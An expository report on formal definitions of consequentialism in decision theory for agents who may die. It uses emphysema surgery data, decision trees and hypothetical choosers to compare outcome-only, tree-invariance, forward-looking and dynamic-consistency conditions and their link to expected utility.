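# Formal definitions of consequentialism for agents who may die

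## Prospects that include a chance of death

Decision theory studies how agents rank options whose results are uncertain. When one possible result is the agent's own death, it matters both how likely the agent is to survive and how good its life is likely to be if it does. Decision theorists use "consequentialist" in several senses, which the next section separates. In the sense used in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, an agent is consequentialist if its ranking of two strategies depends only on the probabilities they give to the final consequences. Moral philosophers use "consequentialism" for a doctrine about what people ought to do, and McCarthy, in *Probability in Ethics*, warns against confusing the two uses.

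### An operation that may kill

Severe emphysema destroys lung tissue and leaves people short of breath. Surgery to remove part of the damaged lung helps some patients and kills others. The National Emphysema Treatment Trial compared this operation with medical therapy in more than 1,200 patients. According to *Update on Pharmaceutical and Minimally Invasive Management Strategies*, 7.9 per cent of the surgical group and 1.3 per cent of the medical group died within 90 days. After six months, exercise capacity had risen by 10 watts in 28 per cent of the surgical group and 4 per cent of the medical group.

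A patient choosing between the two treatments faces two prospects. A prospect is a pair (p, F), where p is the probability of survival and F is the probability distribution of outcomes given survival. The probability of death is 1 − p. The operation is (0.921, F) and medical therapy is (0.987, G). For simplicity, we assume that life after treatment has only two possible outcomes, "improved" and "not improved", and we treat the trial's six-month figures as chances given survival. The probability of "improved" is then 0.28 under F and 0.04 under G.

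The value of p depends on the patient and on the date to which survival is counted. *Management of Refractory Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* reports that the difference in deaths in the same trial had disappeared after two years, so a patient who counts survival to two years would assign nearly equal values of p to the two options. In a subgroup with especially poor lungs, 16 per cent of the surgical patients died and none of the others did. These patients faced a choice between roughly (0.84, F′) with surgery and (1, G′) without it, where F′ and G′ are the distributions for this subgroup.

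The probabilities are also those of the person choosing, given what they can find out. McCarthy discusses a case of Frank Jackson's in which a doctor has three drugs for a minor complaint. Drug A would partly cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, A is (1, partial cure), while B and C are both (1/2, complete cure). B and C are therefore identical prospects, even though only one of them would kill the patient.

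A better F doesn't necessarily mean that an option makes life better, because the option may also change who survives. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* gives the example of a trial in which knee surgery raises the risk of dying, so that the survivors in the two groups are no longer the same sort of people. In a hypothetical case, half the patients are robust and will have mild pain, and the other half are frail and will have severe pain. Surgery does nothing for anybody's knee, but it kills half of the frail patients. A patient who doesn't know which sort he is faces (1, half mild and half severe) without surgery and (0.75, two-thirds mild and one-third severe) with it. Surgery improves F, but his overall chance of mild pain is one half either way. Surgery only replaces a one-in-four chance of severe pain with a one-in-four chance of death, so the probability of survival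 and F have to be judged together.

### Lotteries, rankings and utilities

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. Every prospect is a lottery: it gives death, written d, the probability 1 − p, and gives each outcome x in life the probability p times F(x). A preference ordering is a ranking of lotteries from better to worse, with ties allowed. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. For a prospect this comes to

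EU(p, F) = p · E_F[u] + (1 − p) · u(d),

where E_F[u] is the average utility of the outcomes in life, weighted by F, and u(d) is the utility of death.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function, exactly when the ranking satisfies four axioms. Completeness means that the agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks a first lottery at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, it ranks the first at least as high as the third. Continuity means that a small enough probability of any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

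The standard objection to continuity uses death as its example. Many people say they would not accept any chance of dying in return for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death. This is fairly persuasive evidence of how people behave, but it doesn't prove that a ranking that puts survival first would be irrational.

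### Mixing two prospects

Independence is a claim about mixtures, so it matters how prospects mix. Suppose that a biased coin gives an agent the prospect (p, F) with probability a, and the prospect (q, G) with probability 1 − a. In McCarthy's definition of a compound lottery, the probability of each outcome is the weighted average of its probabilities in the two components. Applied to survival, this gives

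s = ap + (1 − a)q.

Applied to an outcome x in life, it gives apF(x) + (1 − a)qG(x). That is the probability of surviving and getting x. To find the distribution given survival, divide by the probability of survival:

H = [apF + (1 − a)qG] / s.

The mixture is therefore the prospect (s, H). In H, the weight on F is ap/s, which differs from a whenever the two survival probabilities differ and a is not 0 or 1. The safer prospect has more weight in H than in the mixture because the agent is more likely to survive it.

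Take a fair coin and two operations. The first is survivable with probability 0.8 and leaves 30 per cent of survivors in good health. The second is survivable with probability only 0.4, but it leaves 90 per cent of survivors in good health. Out of 1,000 patients who toss the coin, about this many end up in each column:

| Operation | Patients | Survivors | Good health | Poor health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
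| First | 500 | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| Second | 500 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 300 |

Of the survivors, 50 per cent are in good health. This is lower than 60 per cent, the plain average of 30 and 90 per cent, because two-thirds of the survivors had the first operation.

Expected utility, by contrast, averages the values of the two operations using the coin's probabilities. Let good health have utility 1, poor health 0.5 and death 0. The first operation then has expected utility 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 and the second 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The mixture has 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which is halfway between them. The average utility among survivors is 0.65 for the first operation and 0.95 for the second, but 0.75 for the mixture, which is below the halfway value of 0.80. A rule based only on how well survivors fare can therefore evaluate a coin toss between operations in ways that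 expected utility cannot.

When p = 0, the agent is certain to die, so F, the distribution given survival, is undefined. The same problem arises in clinical trials. In *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, the quality-of-life score of a patient who has died is undefined, not low or missing. (0, F) and (0, G) are therefore the same prospect, certain death. The mixture rule is consistent with this. Mixing (p, F), where p is positive, with certain death in proportions a and 1 − a gives (ap, F), which makes survival less likely but leaves the distribution given survival unchanged.

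### Why utility has to come before a distribution of utility

It is often convenient to replace each outcome in F with its utility, so that F becomes a distribution of numbers. This requires the utilities to have been measured, and ranking the outcomes is not enough to measure them. McCarthy shows this with three outcomes, where x is better than y and y is better than z. The numbers 1, 0.9 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0. An even chance of x or z has an expected value of 0.5 on both scales, which is worse than getting y for certain on the first scale and better on the second.

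Spacing the outcomes evenly would settle the matter, but the choice of spacing would be arbitrary. McCarthy imagines a wine connoisseur who can tell many wines apart. If every step in her ranking counts the same, she must be indifferent between two gambles: an even chance of the best wine or a rough house wine, and an even chance of the second-best wine or the house wine one step up. But she may well think that the best wine is worth a large risk and that one house wine is hardly better than another, in which case she would prefer the first gamble.

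The usual remedy is to infer the sizes of the steps between outcomes from the agent's choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then has utility 0.75 if Amsterdam has 0 and Cardiff has 1, or utility 4 if Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5. The zero and the unit are conventional, like those of a temperature scale, and once they are set, the traveller's choices determine the other utilities.

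Nobody in that example risks dying. Choices in which survival is certain are enough to measure the utilities of outcomes in life, but not the utility of death, u(d). That has to be measured separately, and the zero and unit of the scale may already have been chosen by then. If the emphysema patient gives "not improved" utility 0 and "improved" utility 1, the better treatment still depends on u(d). If u(d) = −1, the operation has an expected utility of about 0.18 and medical therapy about 0.03, so the operation is better. If u(d) = −10, the figures are about −0.53 and −0.09, so medical therapy is better. Two patients with these different values of u(d) could agree on every probability and on every choice between outcomes in life.

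Health researchers place death on the utility scale using a question called the standard gamble. In the version described in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, the respondent compares living in some state of health for certain with a gamble that restores perfect health with probability p and otherwise brings immediate death. Death is assigned utility 0 and perfect health utility 1, so the utility of the state is the value of p at which the respondent is indifferent. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* also reports its results on this scale, and treats the two assigned values as a convention because the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Once those are fixed, the respondent's answers must determine how far above or below death each state of health lies. A later section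 discusses how such answers fix the utility of death and what they imply about how much people would give up to survive.

People may rank a health state below death. The questionnaire in *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* lets respondents do this by accepting a treatment that is certain to kill them. Giving death a score of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that death is the worst outcome. Ordinary quality-of-life scores don't help much either, because few questionnaires define a score for death, as *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes* notes. A survival rate and an average score among survivors can't be combined to rank two treatments until someone assigns a score to death.

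The phrase "utility of death" is odd, since a dead person enjoys and suffers nothing. *Life and Death Choices*, a chapter of the textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory*, sensibly treats it as the utility a living person assigns to death when planning, for instance when deciding how much life insurance to buy. In the chapter's model, this utility rises with the money left to the heirs, and the model subtracts a constant to reflect how bad the planner thinks it is to be dead. The pair (p, F) is simpler because it treats every death as the same outcome d. Someone who cares about the size of a bequest, or about a painless death, would need several outcomes for death instead of one.

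### Decision trees, and branches that end early

So far the agent has chosen only once, but many risky choices come in sequence, and decision theorists draw these sequences as trees. The trees in Hammond (2022), *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, have decision nodes, where the agent must act, and chance nodes, where a lottery with strictly positive probabilities determines which branch follows. This report calls decision nodes "choice nodes". Each path through the tree leads to an ending, which has a final outcome. The part of the tree that follows from any node is itself a smaller tree, which Hammond calls a continuation subtree.

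Suppose the emphysema patient can have a second operation if the first brings no improvement. This second operation and its numbers are invented. The patient would survive it with probability 0.9, and half of survivors improve. The decision tree starts with the choice between surgery and medical therapy. The surgery branch leads to a chance node, where the patient dies with probability 0.079. If the patient survives, a second chance node gives a 0.28 probability of improvement. A patient who does not improve then chooses whether to have the second operation.

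A plan is a choice for every choice node the agent might reach, and each plan reduces to a single prospect. "Have the first operation and then stop" is (0.921, F), as before. For "have the second operation if the first doesn't help", we work backwards with the mixture rule. After surviving the first operation, the patient has a 0.28 chance of the prospect (1, improved) and a 0.72 chance of the prospect (0.9, half improved). Together these give a survival probability of 0.28 + 0.648 = 0.928 and a 65 per cent chance of improvement given survival. Mixing in the 7.9 per cent chance of death at the start lowers survival to about 0.855 and does not change the chance of improvement given survival. Compared with stopping after the first operation, the longer plan lowers survival by nearly seven percentage points and more than doubles the chance of improvement among those who live.

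A gambler who loses money at an early chance node still has choices to make, but death ends a branch of the decision tree, so a plan needs no instructions for what comes after it. Only survivors make later choices. When the patient decides about the second operation, the first one's 7.9 per cent risk has dropped to zero, and the options are (1, not improved) and (0.9, half improved). The earlier risk no longer affects the probability of anything that can still happen. The probabilities alone do not settle whether it may still affect how the patient ranks the two options.

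## What "consequentialist" means as a condition on preferences

Some conditions called "consequentialism" concern how an agent ranks whole plans at the start. Others concern what the agent does after some of the uncertainty has been resolved. For example, if a patient has survived one operation, whether the risk she faced in that operation influences her next decision depends on which conditions her preferences satisfy.

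### One hazard and one choice

Suppose an agent first faces a hazard that kills her with probability 0.2. If she survives, she chooses between a safe option, which gives a modest outcome m for certain, and a risky option, which gives a good outcome g with probability 0.75 and otherwise kills her. Call this the hazard tree. At the start, the safe plan is the prospect (0.8, m) and the risky plan is (0.6, g), because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

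Two other trees are useful for comparison. In the upfront tree, the agent chooses between (0.8, m) and (0.6, g) before anything has happened, and a single draw then determines whether she lives. The hazard-free tree has no first hazard, so she chooses between m for certain and the risky option.

| Tree | Safe option | Risky option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard tree, seen from the start | (0.8, m) | (0.6, g) |
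| Hazard tree, seen by a survivor | (1, m) | (0.75, g) |
| Upfront tree | (0.8, m) | (0.6, g) |
| Hazard-free tree | (1, m) | (0.75, g) |

The upfront tree therefore has the same overall probabilities as the hazard tree, and the hazard-free tree offers the same options an agent would have after surviving the hazard.

### Only outcomes and their probabilities

Andrés Perea's *Consequentialism in dynamic games* gives a formal definition for a player who holds a belief about what the other players will do. Let P(s, β) be the probability distribution over final consequences that strategy s produces under belief β. The player is "preference-based consequentialist" if, whenever P(s, β) = P(s′, β′) and P(t, β) = P(t′, β′),

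s is at least as good as t under β if and only if s′ is at least as good as t′ under β′.

In the hazard tree, chance takes the place of the other players.

If s and t give the same distribution under the same belief, we can substitute s for both s′ and t′ and leave the belief unchanged. By the definition, s is then at least as good as t if and only if s is at least as good as itself, which is always true. Swapping s and t shows that t is also at least as good as s, so the player must be indifferent between them. In other words, an agent ranks two options equally if they have the same probabilities of the same final outcomes, however those probabilities arise. We call this the outcome-only condition.

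For staged lotteries, economists call this condition "reduction of compound lotteries". *Consistent Dynamice Choice and Non-Expected Utility Preferences* (Lapied and Toquebeuf, 2007) states a version that needs no probabilities, in which the agent is indifferent between two acts if they have the same outcome in every possible state of the world.

A consequentialist agent who may die is indifferent between a single 40 per cent risk of death and a 20 per cent risk followed, if she survives, by a 25 per cent risk. Ending the danger sooner can't be a reason for her to prefer the single risk unless the extra waiting is part of the outcome.

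### Hammond's condition on trees

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, sets out an approach whose proofs he had published in 1988. It starts from behaviour instead of preferences. A behaviour norm β prescribes one or more acceptable actions at every choice node of every tree. For a tree T, let F(T) be the set of lotteries that the agent could obtain by following some plan, and let Φ(T) be the set it could obtain by acting as the norm prescribes. The norm is consequentialist if

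F(T) = F(T′) implies Φ(T) = Φ(T′).

Call this tree invariance. The shape of the tree may matter only if it changes which lotteries are available.

Hammond constructs F(T) by working backwards. At an ending, F contains only that ending's outcome. At a choice node, it contains everything available on any of the branches that follow. At a chance node, it contains every mixture that takes one lottery from each branch and weights it by that branch's probability. In the hazard tree, the survivor's node gives a set with two members, m for certain and a 0.75 chance of g with death otherwise. Mixing each of these with the initial 0.2 chance of death gives (0.8, m) and (0.6, g). The upfront tree gives the same two lotteries, so tree invariance requires an agent to take the risky option after surviving the hazard if and only if she would choose (0.6, g) upfront.

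Tree invariance alone doesn't connect either of these trees to the hazard-free tree, where the available lotteries are different. For that, Hammond has a separate requirement, consistency in continuation subtrees. Write T(n) for the part of the tree that begins at node n. The norm must then satisfy

β(T(n), n′) = β(T, n′)

at every choice node n′ in that part. The survivor's subtree is the hazard-free tree, so she must choose as she would if there had been no hazard. Hammond considers this requirement almost tautological. Once the agent reaches a node, she really faces only the subtree that starts there, and a different recommendation made earlier would carry no force. But this assumes that the subtree contains everything relevant to her choice, which is just what someone who thinks past dangers matter would deny.

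Hammond also requires an unrestricted domain, meaning that the norm must cover every logically possible finite tree with outcomes of the given kind, even purely hypothetical ones. A patient may only ever face the hazard tree, but a norm that covered only that tree would satisfy tree invariance trivially, because there would be no other tree to compare it with. The one exception is that Hammond removes branches with zero probability, so the norm doesn't prescribe what to do after a hazard that was certain to kill.

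Under the three requirements together, the agent must make the same choice in all three trees. This is an instance of independence, which the next section derives in general. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) includes continuation trees in its statement of the "consequentialist" hypothesis, and notes that Hammond's more recent justification of Bayesian rationality (2022) replaces that hypothesis.

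### Looking only forward

Many later authors use "consequentialism" to mean something close to Hammond's requirement on subtrees, not tree invariance. Examples include Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, and Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*. *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, by Bradley and Stefánsson, states the requirement informally as the choice at any moment depending only on what could occur later. I call this the forward-looking condition.

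Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, define consequentialism for trees with two stages. Their definition requires a single rule that picks out the acceptable options at each final choice node, regardless of the tree in which the node appears. A plan that starts with a best first move must be among the best plans exactly when it follows this rule at every later node it might reach.

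Lapied and Toquebeuf express the condition in terms of information. Let E be what the agent has learned, such as "the hazard did not kill me". If two acts f and g have the same outcomes in every state compatible with E, then the agent, having learned E, is indifferent between them:

f = g on E implies f ∼_E g.

One way to test for the condition is to change the past while keeping the survivor's options fixed. Suppose the first hazard had killed with probability 0.9 instead of 0.01, or the unlucky branch had led to a broken leg instead of death. Neither change affects what the survivor can still get, so neither may affect her choice. If she would have accepted the risky option without the earlier risk, she can't turn it down because she has already risked her life today. Nor can relief at having survived make her more willing to accept it.

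Machina argues that we should not expect agents who do not maximise expected utility to satisfy this condition. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, he says such an agent feels that a risk it has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant.

Gul and Lantto try to respect this point with a weaker condition. If all the options at a later node were also available at the start, and they include a prospect the agent could have obtained by one of its best plans, then that prospect must still be among the best choices at the later node. The agent has no reason to be disappointed, because the best prospect is still available, and no reason to be elated, because nothing new has been added. This condition does not apply to the hazard tree, because neither (1, m) nor (0.75, g) was available at the start, and surviving the hazard makes both options better than they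 were.

### Utilities at the ends of the tree

Game theorists usually write a number at each ending and assume that players maximise its expected value. Perea calls this "utility-based consequentialism". It requires a function w that assigns a number to each consequence, such that s is at least as good as t under belief β if and only if

Σ β(o) · w(c(s, o)) ≥ Σ β(o) · w(c(t, o)),

where the sums run over everything, o, that the other players might do, and c(s, o) is the consequence of s and o together.

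For the hazard tree, this means three numbers, w(m), w(g) and w(d), where d is death. The risky plan is better at the start if

0.6w(g) + 0.4w(d) > 0.8w(m) + 0.2w(d).

Subtracting 0.2w(d) from both sides and dividing by 0.8 gives

0.75w(g) + 0.25w(d) > w(m),

which is the comparison that the survivor makes. The size of the first hazard has dropped out. An agent who uses the same three numbers everywhere must therefore prefer the risky option in all three trees, prefer the safe option in all three, or be indifferent in all three.

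Utility-based consequentialism always implies the preference-based version, but Perea shows that the converse can fail. In his example, the first of three players has three strategies. One ends the game in X or Y, depending only on the third player's move. Another leads to P if the second player makes one move, and the last leads to Q if the second player makes the other, whatever the third player does. The first player prefers X to P and P to Y, each by one unit, so X would have to be two units better than Y. But she is also indifferent between X and Q, and between Q and Y, so X would have to be no better than Y. No single set of utilities for the endings can represent all these preferences.

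The player nevertheless satisfies the preference-based definition. In this game, the probabilities that any two of her strategies give to the endings determine her whole belief about the other players. The definition therefore never requires her to keep the same ranking of two different strategies when her belief changes, so it places no constraint on her.

This oddity arises only in rather special games. Perea proves that the two definitions coincide if the player has only two strategies, if everybody observes all past choices, or if there are only two players and they forget nothing. The proof treats the whole sequence of moves as the consequence. It also assumes that the preferences have an expected utility representation and that no strategy weakly dominates another (is at least as good under every belief and better under some). The agent in the hazard tree has only two strategies, so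 the oddity can't arise there. But an agent who ranks prospects purely by their probabilities may not maximise expected utility, and then the two definitions differ even in simple cases.

### Three people who like certainty

Ana, Ben and Carla all place extra value on being sure to survive. They give m utility 0.7, g utility 1 and death utility 0. They score a single-stage prospect by its expected utility, plus a bonus of 0.1 if survival is certain. In the upfront tree, the safe option scores 0.56 and the risky option 0.6, so they choose the risky one. In the hazard-free tree, the safe option scores 0.8 and the risky option 0.75, so they choose the safe one. All three violate utility-based consequentialism, because no assignment of utilities to the endings could produce both choices.

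They differ only in the hazard tree. Ana scores each plan by its overall probabilities, chooses the risky plan and carries it out if she survives. Ben does the same at the start, but after surviving he scores his remaining options afresh and takes the safe one. Carla scores plans in stages. She gives the survivor's safe option 0.8 and the risky one 0.75, then multiplies both by the 0.8 chance of surviving the hazard to get 0.64 and 0.6. She therefore plans to take the safe option and does so if she survives.

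| Person | Upfront tree | Hazard-free tree | Plan in the hazard tree | Choice after surviving the hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Risky | Safe | Risky | Risky |
| Ben | Risky | Safe | Risky | Safe |
| Carla | Risky | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Ana satisfies the outcome-only condition and tree invariance. She violates the forward-looking condition, because after the hazard she takes a risk that she would refuse in the hazard-free tree.

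Ben's ranking of plans satisfies the outcome-only condition, and his choice after surviving satisfies the forward-looking one. But his behaviour violates tree invariance, because it gives him (0.8, m) in the hazard tree and (0.6, g) in the upfront tree, even though both prospects are available in both trees.

Carla is forward-looking but violates the outcome-only condition, because she ranks (0.8, m) above (0.6, g) when the risks come in stages and below it when they come together. This also violates tree invariance.

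Tree invariance doesn't imply the outcome-only condition either. Suppose Dan maximises expected utility, but when two options have the same overall probabilities, he prefers to face one risk instead of two. The outcome-only condition forbids this preference, but tree invariance allows it because it concerns only the probabilities Dan ends up with, which his tie-breaking never changes.

### Keeping to a plan

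Only Ben fails to do what he planned, which violates dynamic consistency. Bradley and Stefánsson call an agent dynamically consistent in a decision problem if, at each choice node, she implements the plan she chose at the start. Ana does this without being forward-looking, and Carla does it without satisfying the outcome-only condition, so dynamic consistency is separate from both. *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of Compound Lotteries* (Volij 1994) also treats the three as distinct conditions.

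Lapied and Toquebeuf define dynamic consistency in terms of preferences. If two plans can differ only when an event E occurs, the agent must rank them at the start as she would after learning E. In the hazard tree, both plans end in death if the hazard kills, so the agent must rank them at the start as she would after surviving. Ben's two rankings differ, so he violates dynamic consistency.

Whether an agent counts as dynamically consistent can depend on whether the definition is about preferences or choices. Suppose Ben foresees that he will take the safe option after surviving. Bradley and Stefánsson call an agent "sophisticated" if it treats its own future choices as constraints on what it can plan. A sophisticated Ben would plan to take the safe option and then take it, so he would be dynamically consistent in their sense. But he would still wish at the start that he could commit to the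 risky option, so his preferences would remain inconsistent in Lapied and Toquebeuf's sense.

Like "consequentialism", "consistency" has different meanings in different papers. Hammond's consistency in subtrees is the forward-looking condition applied to behaviour. Gul and Lantto call an agent consistent if the plans it chooses always maximise a single ranking of final lotteries. This definition combines keeping to a plan with the outcome-only condition. Ana is consistent in Gul and Lantto's sense but not in Hammond's.

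### What goes into an outcome

All of these verdicts depend on what counts as the same outcome. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug. In one hospital the doctor tosses a coin. In another the doctor gives the dose to the patient he likes better, and neither patient knows which of them that is. Each patient has an even chance of dying in either hospital. If the only outcomes are "lived" and "died", the outcome-only condition requires a patient to be indifferent between the hospitals. If "died after a fair lottery" is a different outcome from "died because of favouritism", and likewise for living, the hospitals have no outcomes in common and the condition lets a patient prefer either one.

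Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a similar case from Peter Diamond, in which a decision maker would rather toss a coin to decide which of two people gets a good than simply give it to one of them. They leave open whether to accommodate this preference by giving up a condition on preferences or by including the chances in the description of the outcomes.

The same device makes Ana a consequentialist in every sense. If "m, without ever having been in danger" has utility 0.8 and the other utilities are as before, her choices in all three trees maximise expected utility. For Carla, suppose that dying after turning down certain survival is worse than other deaths and has utility −0.3. The survivor's risky option is then worth 0.75 − 0.075 = 0.675, which is less than 0.7, so Carla chooses the safe option both in the hazard-free tree and after the hazard. In the upfront tree nobody is offered certain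 survival, so the risky option is still better, at 0.6 against 0.56.

Ben's preferences are harder to accommodate. Both of his plans lead to the same death if the first hazard kills him, so utilities for what happens if he survives cannot make the risky plan better at the start and worse after that hazard. For his preferences to fit, the utility of dying in the first hazard would have to depend on what he had intended to do if he lived.

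Perea allows outcomes to include things that nobody did. In his example, you are about to walk out of an argument with Barbara, and you want to slam the door only if you believe she would have shouted had you stayed. With this preference, you are a consequentialist if the outcome includes what Barbara would have done, but not if it is just the sequence of actions that people took, as game theory usually assumes. The usual assumption distinguishes more outcomes than the one behind the prospect (p, F), because it treats dying in the first hazard and dying from the risky option as different outcomes.

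Hammond accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if the domain of outcomes is wide enough, and that it has meaning only relative to a particular domain. He would rather argue about what belongs in that domain. Amartya Sen, whom he quotes, replies that even with a wider domain, judging actions by their consequences can differ from a duty-based assessment that takes consequences into account. Hammond responds by widening the domain again until the two agree.

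This answer weakens his other requirements. With an unrestricted domain, the norm has to cover trees in which any outcome can appear at any ending. But "m, without ever having been in danger" can't follow a hazard that might have killed the agent. If trees in which it does are logically impossible, the norm has many fewer trees to cover, and some of the comparisons that constrained the agent disappear. This is probably a more serious problem than the tautology, because an argument that needs those comparisons can't be made without them. The conditions constrain the agent fully only if death is a single outcome and the outcomes in life leave out past dangers.

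### The moral doctrine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the moral doctrine as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. An agent who cares only about her own survival could satisfy every formal condition above without being a utilitarian. Classic utilitarians judged an act by its actual consequences rather than its likely ones, so for them a reckless operation could be right if it happened to turn out best. The formal conditions, however, concern choices made before anyone knows the outcome. Hammond adds assumptions about individual welfare to derive a social objective with the form of classical utilitarianism, which the formal conditions alone don't imply.

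### The conditions compared

The table shows how each condition applies to the hazard example when death is a single outcome and the outcomes m and g include no record of past danger.

| Condition | What it rules out | Who violates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome-only condition | Ranking the same overall probabilities differently because the risks come in stages | Carla, Dan |
| Tree invariance | Ending up with (0.8, m) in the hazard tree and (0.6, g) in the upfront tree, or the reverse | Ben, Carla |
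| Unrestricted range of trees | Having no answer for trees that the agent will never face | None of them |
| Forward-looking condition, or Hammond's consistency in subtrees | Choosing differently after the hazard than in the hazard-free tree | Ana |
| Utility-based consequentialism | Any difference between the choices in the three trees, except when the options are tied | Ana, Ben, Carla; also Dan, because of his tie-breaking |
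| Dynamic consistency (not a form of consequentialism) | Planning to take the risky option and then taking the safe one, or the reverse | Ben |

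## How the conditions lead to expected utility

Expected utility follows from completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Hammond's conditions on behaviour in decision trees imply the first three, and continuity is a separate assumption. Most arguments for independence use trees like the hazard tree, except that the unlucky branch can lead to any prospect, not only death.

### From behaviour to a ranking

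A tree's menu is the set of lotteries available in it. Under tree invariance, the lotteries an agent may end up with depend only on the menu, so a rule C assigns to each finite menu M the set C(M) of those lotteries. C(M) is never empty, because the norm prescribes at least one action at every choice node. X counts as at least as good as Y if C({X, Y}) contains X. This ranking is complete, since the agent must end up with one or the other.

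Transitivity is harder to prove. Hammond adapts his 1988 proof, which uses a tree that includes a choice between two lotteries. For any menu M that contains X, Y and perhaps other lotteries, the agent at the first node either takes one of the others or moves on to a second node, where it chooses between X and Y. Every lottery in M is available in this tree, so the agent ends up with C(M).

Suppose that C(M) contains X. The agent can reach X only through the second node, so it must accept X there. By consistency in subtrees, it would also accept X if it faced only the choice between X and Y, so X is at least as good as Y. If Y is also at least as good as X, the agent accepts Y at the second node too, and C(M) contains Y as well.

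Suppose X is at least as good as Y, Y is at least as good as Z, and the agent is offered all three. If it accepts Z, it also accepts Y, and if it accepts Y, it also accepts X. It therefore accepts X whichever option it accepts, so X is at least as good as Z. For example, a patient can't prefer surgery to drugs, drugs to no treatment, and no treatment to surgery.

The result also excludes a patient who finds two treatments impossible to compare. But completeness follows directly from the requirement that the norm declare at least one of the treatments acceptable. The proof therefore shows that a complete ranking describes what she does, but not that she was able to compare the treatments before she chose.

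### From a survived hazard to independence

Consider a tree that starts with a chance node. With probability a, the agent reaches a choice between X and Y, and with probability 1 − a, it gets Z. The menu contains two lotteries, aX + (1 − a)Z and aY + (1 − a)Z.

By consistency in subtrees, the agent accepts X at the choice node exactly when X is at least as good as Y. By tree invariance, the lottery that results from this must be one the agent would accept if it chose directly between the two mixtures. Therefore

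aX + (1 − a)Z is at least as good as aY + (1 − a)Z if and only if X is at least as good as Y.

This equivalence is the independence condition. If Z is certain death and a = 0.8, the tree is the hazard tree from the previous section. The proof requires a to be positive, because with a = 0 both mixtures would be Z, and the equivalence would make the agent indifferent between any X and any Y. Hammond excludes zero probabilities to avoid a trivial result of this kind.

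An ordering that satisfies independence may still not be an expected utility ranking. In Hammond's counterexample, an agent ranks lotteries over three outcomes, a, b and c. It always prefers the lottery with the lower probability of c, and uses the probability of a only to break ties. If c is death, this agent puts survival first. Its ranking satisfies every condition on trees, but no single utility function represents it. Adding continuity rules out this ranking and implies that the agent must maximise expected utility. A later section discusses whether continuity is reasonable when death is an outcome.

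### Three conditions on preferences

In 1991, Karni and Schmeidler reached a similar conclusion from conditions on preferences. As Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, report it, the outcome-only condition, the forward-looking condition and dynamic consistency can hold together only under expected utility. To see why, take a hazard that the agent survives with probability a, and compare four statements:

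1. In a single draw, the agent prefers (ap, F) to (aq, G).
2. Before the hazard, it prefers the plan that leads survivors to (p, F) to the plan that leads them to (q, G).
3. After surviving the hazard, it prefers (p, F) to (q, G).
4. With no hazard at all, it prefers (p, F) to (q, G).

The outcome-only condition makes 1 and 2 equivalent, because the overall probabilities are the same. Dynamic consistency makes 2 and 3 equivalent, and the forward-looking condition does the same for 3 and 4. So 1 holds exactly when 4 does. The equivalence fails between 1 and 2 for Carla, between 2 and 3 for Ben, and between 3 and 4 for Ana. The same reasoning works if any other prospect replaces death in the unlucky branch, which gives independence in general. Expected utility follows if the ranking is also complete, transitive and continuous.

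Sarin and Wakker then derive independence without probabilities, using only two rules. The first is folding back, the usual way to solve a decision tree, which starts at the end, replaces each late node with an equally good sure outcome, and uses these outcomes to evaluate the earlier nodes. The second is that swapping or combining two consecutive chance events makes no difference.

Their example is an ice-cream vendor whose profit depends on the weather and the size of the crowd. The argument also works for a patient who doesn't know whether her heart is weak or strong, or whether her tumour grows slowly or fast. Each treatment gives her some chance of survival in each of the four cases. These chances can replace the vendor's profits, because the outcomes in the proof can be numbers from any interval.

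If she folds back a tree in which she learns about her heart first, her evaluation of the two weak-heart cases can't depend on what would happen if her heart were strong. So if two treatments differ only in the weak-heart cases, the chances they share in the other two cases don't affect how she ranks them. If she learns about the tumour first, the same holds for the two slow-tumour cases. Because these groups overlap, a 1968 theorem by W. M. Gorman implies that the same holds for every case and every combination of cases. This is the sure-thing principle, the form that independence takes when the probabilities are unknown.

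The argument for independence needs both orders of events. If a patient only ever learned about her heart first, she could use almost any rule at each node, and her evaluations would still agree with a single table of the four cases without satisfying independence.

The resulting score is a sum of four terms, one for each case. Sarin and Wakker need a further assumption to get from this sum to expected utility, for instance that the probabilities are known and the two rules hold for all events. They regard this as a small step.

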